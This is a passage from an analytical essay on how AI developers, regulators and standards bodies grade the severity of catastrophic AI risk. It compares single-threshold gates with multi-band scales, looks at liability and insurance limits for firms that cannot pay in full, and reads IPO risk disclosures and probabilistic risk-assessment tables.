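| Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic | No number | No number | None |

OpenAI's 2025 definition implies a rate of anywhere from about $11 million a victim, if "hundreds of billions" means $100 billion and "thousands" means 9,000, to $900 million, if they mean $900 billion and 1,000. At the lowest limits, $100 billion and 1,000 victims, a purely financial disaster has to meet a stricter test than a deadly one. If a life is valued at $10 million, the financial limit is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, ten times the number that would be enough. The survey by Saeri and colleagues set a looser test for financial losses, with an implied rate of only $100,000 a life. These differences would matter little on a scale with many bands, where they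 would move a risk by one step, but with a single threshold they determine whether a risk gets the full response or none.

The word "or" in OpenAI's governance framework creates a similar problem. An incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both limits. Yet at the framework's implied rate of $20 million a death, it would do $1.8 billion of harm, almost twice the financial limit. The limits also apply only to single incidents, so a hundred AI-assisted attacks that each killed ten people would cause a thousand deaths without any attack reaching 50. A developer could fix both problems by adding deaths and money together and counting related incidents as one, and would still need only one category.

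### Whether one response fits everything above the gate

The claim that everything in the single category deserves the same response is harder to defend. OpenAI has never worked that way. In 2023 it rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical so that it could apply "more tailored mitigations". It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. Its 2025 framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Anthropic similarly distinguishes AI that helps to make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from AI that helps to develop new ones (CB-2).

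| Level | What a model at this level can do | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High, OpenAI | Significantly increase existing routes to severe harm | Security controls during development and, for most risks, safeguards before release |
| Critical, OpenAI | Open a new route to severe harm, without ready precedent | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |
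| CB-1, Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on the model's answers, control of access, tests for ways around the safeguards, and security measures |
| CB-2, Anthropic | Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |

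OpenAI defines its two levels, High and Critical, mainly by what a model can do, though severity plays some part. OpenAI justifies the Critical level for biology by noting that a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could kill millions of people. A model is High if it helps a novice to make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole production of a regulated agent without human help. The pathogen and the death toll could be the same in both cases.

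The same level can also require different responses. A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires safeguards against misuse, but in AI self-improvement the framework requires only security controls. High in that category means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable research engineer. The Critical level there depends on how much a model speeds up AI research. OpenAI justifies that level by the danger that new risks would appear faster than people could oversee them, and doesn't estimate deaths.

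Anthropic once set its upper threshold by severity. In the April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for new weapons applied to weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic changed this in May, and the threshold now applies if a well-funded team could use the model to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote still requires that the weapon could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

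On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, notes that Anthropic called the revision a clarification in the technical report on Claude Opus 4.8. That description understates the change, because the harm required fell from far beyond COVID-19 to the level of COVID-19, while the capability required rose from significant help to replacing an expert. A defender of the single category could reasonably take encouragement from this, since Anthropic replaced a severity threshold far above its ordinary one with something easier to test about three months after the policy's February rewrite.

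Anthropic's own commitments also differ little between the two levels, so one response would nearly fit both. It promises protections "at least as strong" for new weapons as for known ones, and the main difference is the range of uses they cover. But its recommendations for the whole industry show a larger difference in what it considers necessary. It thinks developers should guard against individuals, small teams and opportunistic thieves for known weapons, but should be able to withstand well-resourced attackers for new ones, with security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this level would protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against theft by states. Anthropic does not commit to this level unilaterally.

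The burden of the response affects how honestly a company uses its gate. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because higher thresholds would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. If a single gate triggered the fullest response, it would concentrate that incentive there. Anthropic had also come to regard specifying safeguards for levels further in the future as "overly rigid", and it stopped doing so.

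### How developers applied the levels in 2026

OpenAI first used its Critical level in 2026, for a model called Astra. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI established this by testing what the model could do, and did not need to estimate how many people an attack would kill. The result triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

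This is good evidence that a gate can work without grading severity. It also shows that the threshold can move while the harm it guards against stays the same. In 2023 the corresponding test at the Critical level required exploits across all software projects. The 2025 version requires exploits only in many hardened, critical systems, which is close to what OpenAI found in Astra. OpenAI justified both versions by citing the danger that a lone actor could cause a catastrophe.

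OpenAI's response to a Critical model was less settled than the threshold for one. In 2025 the company had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not yet specified them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. OpenAI had by then paused some internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These measures depend on how much access a model has and how far OpenAI trusts it. They are much more finely graded than a single gate, but they are not graded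 by severity either.

Defenders of a low gate recommend acting even when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. Anthropic's case involved another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. OpenAI says that it, too, has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

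Developers can still disagree about which dangers meet the severity threshold. While OpenAI was preparing to put a model at its highest level for cybersecurity, Anthropic's policy no longer mentioned cyber operations. Anthropic gave no explanation, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think cyber operations unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. If that is right, the companies differ because they set different thresholds. A cyberattack could plausibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without threatening humanity or destabilising the world.

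### Deciding whether to act and how much to spend

Defenders of the single category answer the criticisms in the previous section by saying that a gate is meant for deciding whether to act, not for dividing a budget. If so, Cox's complaint that a matrix cannot guide spending is true but irrelevant.

The reply is largely convincing for laws. A legislature has to decide, yes or no, whether a developer must assess and report each risk. A threshold of 50 deaths is low enough to include every outcome that lawmakers could reasonably worry about, and having to assess a risk is much less of a burden than having to halt development. The reply is similarly convincing for a claim that a model cannot cause severe harm at all, as in DeepMind's safety case.

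The reply is weaker for the developers themselves, because they can choose how much to do about a risk. Suppose the company with the $10 million safeguard could also buy a stronger one, which costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of the event by a further 0.1 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, the stronger safeguard is worth buying only if the event would kill more than 100,000 people. It would be well worth the money against extinction but not against an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a company whose scale puts both in one category can't tell from the rating which case it faces.

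Developers could avoid the question only by applying every available safeguard to every risk above the gate, and none has committed to that. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The meaning of "sufficiently" must depend on the size of the harm, or the company will accept the same probability of eight billion deaths as of a thousand. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it considers both the scale and the probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

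OpenAI has also used severity to set testing priorities within a single category. Its Preparedness Framework puts biological and chemical weapons in one category, with one pair of thresholds. OpenAI adds in a footnote that it will prioritize tests of biological capabilities because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. A defender of a single top category can point out that OpenAI did this without adding severity bands. But the comparison was easy, and because OpenAI gave no figures, an outsider cannot tell how large a difference in severity would change its priorities again.

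## The case for measuring only the company's own loss

A company that can choose how much to spend on a safeguard also has to choose whose losses to count. The narrowest answer is to count only its own. A company-wide severity scale would then stop at the company ceasing to exist, since a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Governments would deal with harm to anyone else.

### Why a company might stop at its own ruin

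The two best-known guides to company risk management lend this view some support. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, defines it as the possibility that events will affect a company's strategy and business objectives. Under both definitions, an event is a risk to a company only if it could affect something the company is trying to achieve.

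American company law also supports measuring only the company's own loss. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1970 that the one social responsibility of a business is to increase its profits, so long as it "stays within the rules of the game". Lawmakers write the rules, so putting a price on public harm is their job. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about American companies, took a similar view in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). A shareholder in Meta argued that its directors should weigh the damage the company did to the wider economy, because investors who own shares across the economy also bear that damage. The court dismissed the claim and held that directors owe their duties to investors as shareholders of that one company.

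Measuring only the company's own loss also has a technical advantage, because it gives the top band an upper limit. On ICAO's model scale for enterprises, that band runs from half of the company's assets to all of them, so the largest loss in it is only twice the smallest. In the invented example of the lawsuit, the attack and the loss of control, suppose that the firm is worth $20 billion and that any of the three events would end it. Its expected annual losses are then $1 billion from the lawsuit, $100 million from the attack and $2 million from the loss of control. The matrix ranked the three events in this order, so its ranking is correct by this measure.

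The drawback of this consistency is that the owners would pay at most $2 million a year to remove a risk with 820,000 expected deaths a year, or about $2.40 per expected death.

Neither ISO 31000 nor COSO requires a company to measure only its own loss, because a company's objectives need not be financial. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 mentions of Anthropic's "Company Purpose" in the company's preliminary IPO prospectus. That purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. By ISO's definition, extinction would be a total failure of that objective, regardless of its effect on the company's assets.

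The argument from directors' duties is also weaker for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. But Delaware law allows only shareholders with a minimum stake to sue over the balance, so the public has no claim. A duty to balance two interests also doesn't specify how a risk manager should rate a million deaths against a billion-dollar loss.

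### What the owners would pay to prevent a catastrophe

A company's own loss can be smaller than the harm it does. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full the damages it legally owes. Such a party tends to take too little care because it ignores the part of the harm it could never pay for.

In the earlier formula, a safeguard that lowers the yearly probability of an event by d was worth buying if d × s × v exceeded its cost C. Let H stand for the harm in money (s × v) and W for the value of the firm. The public gains from the safeguard if

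d × H > C,

but the owners gain only if

d × min(H, W) > C,

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. For any harm up to W the two tests agree. Above W, the owners' side of the inequality stops growing.

Suppose a firm is worth $50 billion and an event has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. Suppose also that courts would make the firm pay for all the harm, as far as it was able, and that its owners care only about their average loss.

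| Harm if the event happens | Owners' loss | Most the owners would pay each year to prevent it | Expected public loss each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| $60 billion (6,000 deaths at $10 million each) | $50 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| $60 trillion (6 million deaths) | $50 billion | $50 million | $60 billion |
| $82,000 trillion (extinction) | $50 billion | $50 million | $82 trillion |

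When an event causes $60 billion in harm, the owners' incentive to prevent it is still five-sixths of what it should be, so a scale that measures only the company's own loss would do little damage. When the harm is $60 trillion, the incentive is 1/1,200 of what it should be. Both events are mass-casualty outcomes, so the case for such a scale fails at harms well short of extinction.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. MacMinn (2002) notes in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that when a firm cannot pay in full, the two rules give it different incentives.

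Suppose one safeguard costs the firm $10 million a year and halves the probability of the $60 billion event, and a second costs $14 million a year and halves it again. The second is worth $15 million a year to the public but only $12.5 million to the owners, so under strict liability they would buy only the first. Their safeguard costs and expected liability would then total $35 million a year. If negligence law required both safeguards, the owners would buy both, because they could avoid liability by spending $24 million a year. This works only while proper care costs less than the owners' expected loss. For the $60 trillion event, proper care might cost $1 billion a year, and no owner would spend that to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

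Real developers can be worth much more than $50 billion. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's value at the offer price at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims. On the same assumptions, its owners would pay up to $1.5 billion a year to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of ruin. That is still only a fortieth of the expected public loss from the $60 trillion event. Victims could collect far less than $1.5 trillion, because most of that value rests on future profits that a catastrophe would wipe out. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases.

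One objection is that the owners would die in an extinction too, so they have every reason to prevent it. That is true, but counting their deaths raises their loss by less than one might expect. If the $50 billion firm had 1,000 owners and each valued their own life at $10 million, their deaths would add $10 billion to their loss, and they would pay $60 million a year instead of $50 million. People may also care about their families and about strangers, and the founders of an AI company may care a great deal, but a scale that measures only the company's loss leaves that concern out.

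### How a prospectus words the end of the world

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) asked how the lawyers would phrase the possibility that a company might end civilisation. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), they wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This phrase is as broad as the open-ended top band of a severity scale.

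Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. Many of these warnings end by describing harm to the company. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. Anthropic lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business". It describes a serious accident at another developer in similar terms, as a source of public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses".

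SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, described a much smaller harm in the same way. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* reports that the company's prospectus mentions allegations that people used its AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. SpaceX said this could lead to lawsuits, liability and government action, including the loss of access to some markets. Here the company's loss is at least a rough measure of the harm, because the people in the images are alive and can complain to a court or a regulator.

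Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts such harms only as possible costs to itself. The filing also counts Anthropic's public statements about the dangers of AI among these costs, since they "may be used against us in litigation". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and "in the passive voice".

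These criticisms describe the document fairly, but a prospectus is weak evidence of how a company ranks risks internally, because its purpose is to warn investors. According to Reuters, such disclosures also help protect companies from later lawsuits and do not necessarily mean that the company expects the outcome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, written for another purpose, defines catastrophic risk by harm to the world.

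The prospectus is better evidence of what investors can take into account. Harm to other people affects investors through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and extinction would end all of these. In an aside on whether to buy Anthropic's shares or its bonds, thezvi writes that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore extinction, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan.

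Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that is ordered by severity and notes who was harmed. His examples include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI. Such a statement would cover losses that shareholders don't bear. It would be less useful for the most severe outcomes, because a register of harms that people have already suffered cannot include extinction.

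### Standards that rate harm to other people

Friedman's division of labour leaves public harm to regulators, but they need someone to estimate it. California and the European Union have given much of that work back to developers, whose own assessments must cover harm to the public. A company whose severity scale measures only its own losses would have no estimate of that harm to report. Several standards for rating harm to others already exist, and they differ from an enterprise scale mainly in whose loss they measure.

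The oldest of them is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company judges the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether anyone can remedy it. If the company cannot deal with everything at once, it should begin with the most severe impacts and any that would become impossible to remedy if it waited.

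The European Union uses the same three criteria in its rules on sustainability reporting. Under the principle of double materiality, a company must report on a matter if it significantly affects the company's finances, or if it involves a significant effect by the company on people or the environment. The enterprise view in effect keeps only the first test. EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, but they kept both tests. For possible harm to human rights, the reporting standards also put severity ahead of likelihood. That would correct the ranking of the lawsuit above the loss of control, provided that the company had rated the loss of control as more severe.

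Two other methods deal specifically with AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In 2024, the Council of Europe adopted HUDERIA, a way of assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

| Standard | How a company judges severity | Separate level for extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Scale, scope and whether anyone can remedy the harm | No |
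| EU double materiality, impact test | The same three criteria, plus likelihood for harm that has not yet happened | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Magnitude of harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, alongside probability; no fixed bands | No. Developers should stop work safely where risks are catastrophic, but the term has no numerical definition |
| HUDERIA | Scale, scope and reversibility, alongside probability | No |

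An assessor could still use scope to tell a mass-casualty outcome from extinction, because eight billion victims are more than 10,000. Remediability is less useful because it concerns whether the victims can recover. Nobody can remedy even one death, so an attack that kills 10,000 people and an event that kills everyone both get the worst possible rating, even though humanity could recover from the attack.

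### Making the company's loss larger

Another response is to keep the enterprise scale and try to raise the loss at its top. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two ways to do this. A government can require anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to own a minimum amount of assets or to carry liability insurance.

If the law required the $50 billion firm to hold $60 billion, its owners would have the right incentive to prevent the $60 billion event. To have the right incentive to prevent the $60 trillion event, they would need to hold 1,200 times the firm's present value. Shavell warns that such requirements may shut out parties that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile. A $60 trillion requirement would shut out every developer, so it would in effect be a ban.

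Whether compulsory insurance encourages a firm to take care depends on whether the insurer can observe its safeguards. Suppose the firm must buy $60 billion of cover at a fair price, which is $60 million a year at the original probability. If the insurer can observe the safeguards and cuts the premium as the probability falls, the firm saves exactly what the public gains. If the insurer cannot observe them, the premium stays at $60 million whatever the firm does. The owners then have no financial reason to take care, whereas without insurance they would have spent up to $50 million on it. Shavell also finds that insurance improves incentives when the insurer can observe care and dilutes them when it cannot. AI is a difficult case for insurers, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that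 the customer cannot explain.

Insurance against the largest harms may not be available. A fair premium against the $60 trillion event would be $60 billion a year, more than the firm is worth, and an insurer that could not pay the claim would be judgment proof too. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise. Many insurers are also trying to limit what they already cover. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law.

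Another obstacle, besides money, is that liability and insurance pay out after the harm and need a claimant, a court and a solvent defendant or insurer. Extinction would remove all of them. An inescapable dystopia might leave victims alive but with no court that would hear them. Bloomberg Law concedes that if AI did harm on a civilisational scale, insurance "may largely become irrelevant".

One way around this is to sue before the catastrophe. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But courts normally award damages only for an injury that has happened, and the feared one has not.

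The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts instead award punitive damages after smaller accidents. If an AI system caused limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the larger risk it had run. Suppose such a near miss has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. For the $60 billion event, the $50 billion firm ignores $10 billion of harm, or $10 million a year on average, so a $1 billion award after a near miss would make up the difference, and the firm could pay it. For the $60 trillion event, the award would have to be about $6 trillion, which the firm again could not pay.

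Weil's proposal would still help. A 1 percent chance of a ruinous award costs the owners an expected $500 million a year, ten times what they would otherwise pay to prevent the catastrophe, and they would spend that money on preventing near misses. The public gains if the same safeguards also prevent the catastrophe. But $500 million is less than 1 percent of the expected public loss from the $60 trillion event, and it would be no higher if the event were extinction. The proposal also works only if a near miss comes first.

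## Adding bands above the present top

A company's own loss stops growing once the company fails, but a scale for harm to other people doesn't have to stop there. An organisation can keep its matrix and add severity bands above the present top, each starting at a multiple of the previous band's threshold, so that the rating keeps rising with the number of victims. This would help a developer assess the $1 billion safeguard discussed earlier, which was worth buying only against events that would kill more than 100,000 people.

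### Six levels from one death to 500 million

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, contains the most detailed scale of this kind for AI. Its framework is based on a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance that a sequence of failures will damage a reactor's core. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to the outside world, and describe step by step how each could lead to harm. They then give each scenario one of six Harm Severity Levels.

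| Level | Deaths from | Width | Damage from, as printed | Damage at $10 million a death | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 20 | $10 million | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | 35 | $200 million | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | 57 | $7 billion | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | 88 | $40 billion | $400 billion | The Iraq War |
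| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | 143 | $35 trillion | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | 16 | $400 trillion | $5,000 trillion | A third world war |

The thresholds come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If F(k) is the k-th number in the sequence, then

upper end of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7), rounded.

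The eighth Fibonacci number, F(8), is 21, so level 1 ends at about 20 deaths. Multiplying 21 by the next Fibonacci number, 34, gives 714, so level 2 ends at about 700. Multiplying in turn by 55, 89 and 144 gives 39,270, then 3,495,030, then 503,284,320, which the framework rounds to 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million for levels 3, 4 and 5.

On a logarithmic scale, each of the first five levels is about 1.6 times as wide as the one below it. The designers say this faster-than-exponential growth reflects the way AI harms can cascade through society. This reason is doubtful, because the way harm spreads affects how likely each death toll is, not how finely a scale should measure it. They also chose the starting number and the number of levels to produce practical sizes, so the formula is only a convenient way to pick thresholds. Its drawback is that level 5 is the widest band, and misclassifying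 an event there involves hundreds of millions of lives. Six bands of equal logarithmic width would cover the same range, each spanning a factor of about 45.

The main improvement is a narrower top band. The formula would end level 6 at about 117 billion deaths, which is 14 times the number of people alive, so in practice the level ends at extinction. Its highest death toll is therefore about 16 times its lowest, compared with millions of times for a top band that starts at 1,000 deaths.

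### Errors in the conversion from deaths

The designers convert the death tolls into other kinds of harm, so that each level should represent about the same amount of harm on every measure. Four of the six dollar thresholds equal $10 million per death, but the other two do not.

The printed threshold for level 4 is $40 billion, a tenth of what the same rate would give. This is probably a mistake, because Hurricane Katrina is given as an example of level 3 but did more than $100 billion of damage, which would put it in level 4. A threshold of $400 billion would keep it in level 3. The printed threshold for level 6 is $400 trillion, while the rate would give $5,000 trillion. This difference may be deliberate, since $5,000 trillion is far more than all the wealth in the world.

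The row for lost jobs has a plainer error. Its thresholds for levels 1 to 4 are 300, 6,000, 200,000 and 12 million people out of work for a year or more, which is about 300 times the number of deaths at each level. At that ratio, level 5 should start at about a billion, but the printed figure is 15,000. An assessor who followed the table would put the loss of 15,000 jobs a level above the loss of 12 million. Anyone adopting the scale should correct these entries first.

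Other rows describe geopolitical, environmental and social harm in words, so a disaster with few deaths can get a high rating. Elsewhere, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* lists a system that disempowers humanity as a level 6 example, without giving a death toll.

### From two levels to one rating

Assessors also choose one of nine Likelihood Levels for the chance that the harm will occur within a set period, such as one year or five. Level 8 means a chance of 1 in 10 or more, and each level below it covers chances ten times smaller. Each level has familiar examples. Rolling a six is level 8, a royal flush on the first deal in poker is level 3, and level 1 includes a dinosaur-killing asteroid hitting Earth in a given year.

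If a scenario has several steps, assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, a 10 percent chance that someone then misuses it, and a 10 percent chance that the misuse succeeds. The scenario's probability is 0.5 percent, which is level 6.

A table then turns the severity level and the likelihood level into a risk level from 0 to 9.

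| Probability over the period | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
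| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Less than 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier example, the five-by-five matrix ranked the attack (B) above the loss of control (C), although C had far more expected deaths. The extra bands correct this order. The attack would kill 10,000 people (severity level 3) and has a probability of 0.5 percent a year, so its risk level is 5. Loss of control would kill everyone (severity level 6). Its probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 lies on the border between two likelihood levels, so its risk level is 7 or 8.

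The correction also holds if the estimate for C changes a lot. At any probability down to 1 in 100 million a year, C has a risk level of at least 6 and ranks above B. C is the larger risk down to about 6 in a billion a year, so the table ranks this pair correctly over almost all of that range.

The firm-ending judgment (A) has a risk level of 6 if the $20 billion counts as damage. That puts it between C and B, which matches their order by expected monetary loss when a life is valued at $10 million. But the framework measures harm to society, and the claimants receive the money, so an assessor could reasonably give A a much lower rating.

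Level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million and level 0 begins at 1 in a trillion, so the likelihood scale has no level for the four orders of magnitude between them. An extinction risk of 1 in a billion, with 8.2 expected deaths, falls in this gap. Its risk level is 6 if the assessor rounds the probability up to level 1, and 0 if the assessor rounds it down to level 0.

### Where the scale still compresses

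Severity level 6 still includes both a war that kills 500 million people and extinction, and its column in the severity table doesn't mention extinction. If the war has a 1 in 50 chance and extinction a 1 in 150 chance, the war's risk level is 9 and extinction's is 8, although the expected deaths are 10 million from the war and about 55 million from extinction. The inequality for misordered risks given earlier still applies, but death tolls in this band can differ by a factor of at most 16.

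A more serious limit is that the designers raised the top of the severity scale but capped the output scale at 9. A 1 in 10 chance of 3.5 million deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 500 million deaths both score 9, although the expected deaths are 350,000 and 50 million. Certain extinction would also score 9, with about 23,000 times the expected deaths of the smallest risk at that level.

One more risk level would break the tie between severity levels 5 and 6 in the top row. For probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the risk level rises by one with each severity level, from 3 to 8. Under the same rule, the top row would run from 5 to 10. The extra level would still not separate the war from extinction.

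Rank reversal also remains possible between severity levels. An event with a 20 percent chance of killing 1,000 people has a risk level of 7. An event with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing 400 million has a risk level of 6, although it has 20,000 expected deaths and the first event has 200. Some progress still doesn't change the severity level. The better emergency planning in the earlier example, for instance, would leave the attack (B) at level 3.

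Two rules in the framework push results towards the new maximum rating. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the final rating is the highest of their estimates. The summary then shows the highest rating for each group of system features. Both rules guard against underestimating a danger, but they favour high ratings, where the scale distinguishes least between outcomes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* partly compensates with a second output, a matrix that counts the scenarios in each combination of severity and likelihood, which shows whether a 9 came from severity level 5 or level 6.

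### Other graded scales for AI and global risks

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler scale with tenfold steps: 0 to 10 deaths, 11 to 100, and so on. Because the steps are narrower, the outcomes within each band differ less in severity. But the paper's example range ends at 10 million deaths, and extinction would kill 820 times as many people. If everything beyond that range went into one further band, that band would be wider than any of the six Harm Severity Levels. Three more tenfold steps would extend the scale to extinction.

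For a worked example, Raman and colleagues refer readers to the harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents that taxonomy mainly as a consistent way to identify harms from AI. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* later added measurable criteria for severity, in a five-level scale based on CSET's categories, and uses a language model to apply the scale to reports of AI incidents.

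A related version, which MIT FutureTech used in the expert survey described earlier, shows that measurable criteria alone don't solve the problem. Its top level for physical harm is "more than a million deaths or existential threat to humanity". The designers had extinction in mind but put it in the same band as an event that kills about one person in 8,000.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017) includes severity levels beyond human extinction. It distinguishes five sizes of catastrophe: more than a billion victims, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction, the end of all life on Earth, and the destruction of every civilisation in the visible universe. But the final rating is a colour that depends mainly on the probability of extinction over the next 100 years.

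| Colour | Probability of extinction in 100 years | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | The approach of a war like the one feared in the Cuban missile crisis |
| Red | 10 to 100% | Failure to control AI |
| Orange | 0.1 to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001 to 0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Green | 0.00001 to 0.001% | Asteroid impact |
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant |

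The size of a catastrophe has some influence on its colour. Turchin and Denkenberger give four dangers a probability of 1 to 10 percent this century. AI, which they think could end all life, is red. Synthetic biology (extinction) and nuclear war (the collapse of civilisation) are orange, and a natural pandemic that kills about a billion people is yellow. Moving from a billion deaths to extinction therefore raises the colour by one step, as a hundredfold increase in probability usually does. The number of deaths alone could not justify a factor of 100, since extinction would kill only about eight times as many people. They reason that any global catastrophe has at least a 1 percent chance of leading to extinction, which fits that factor well.

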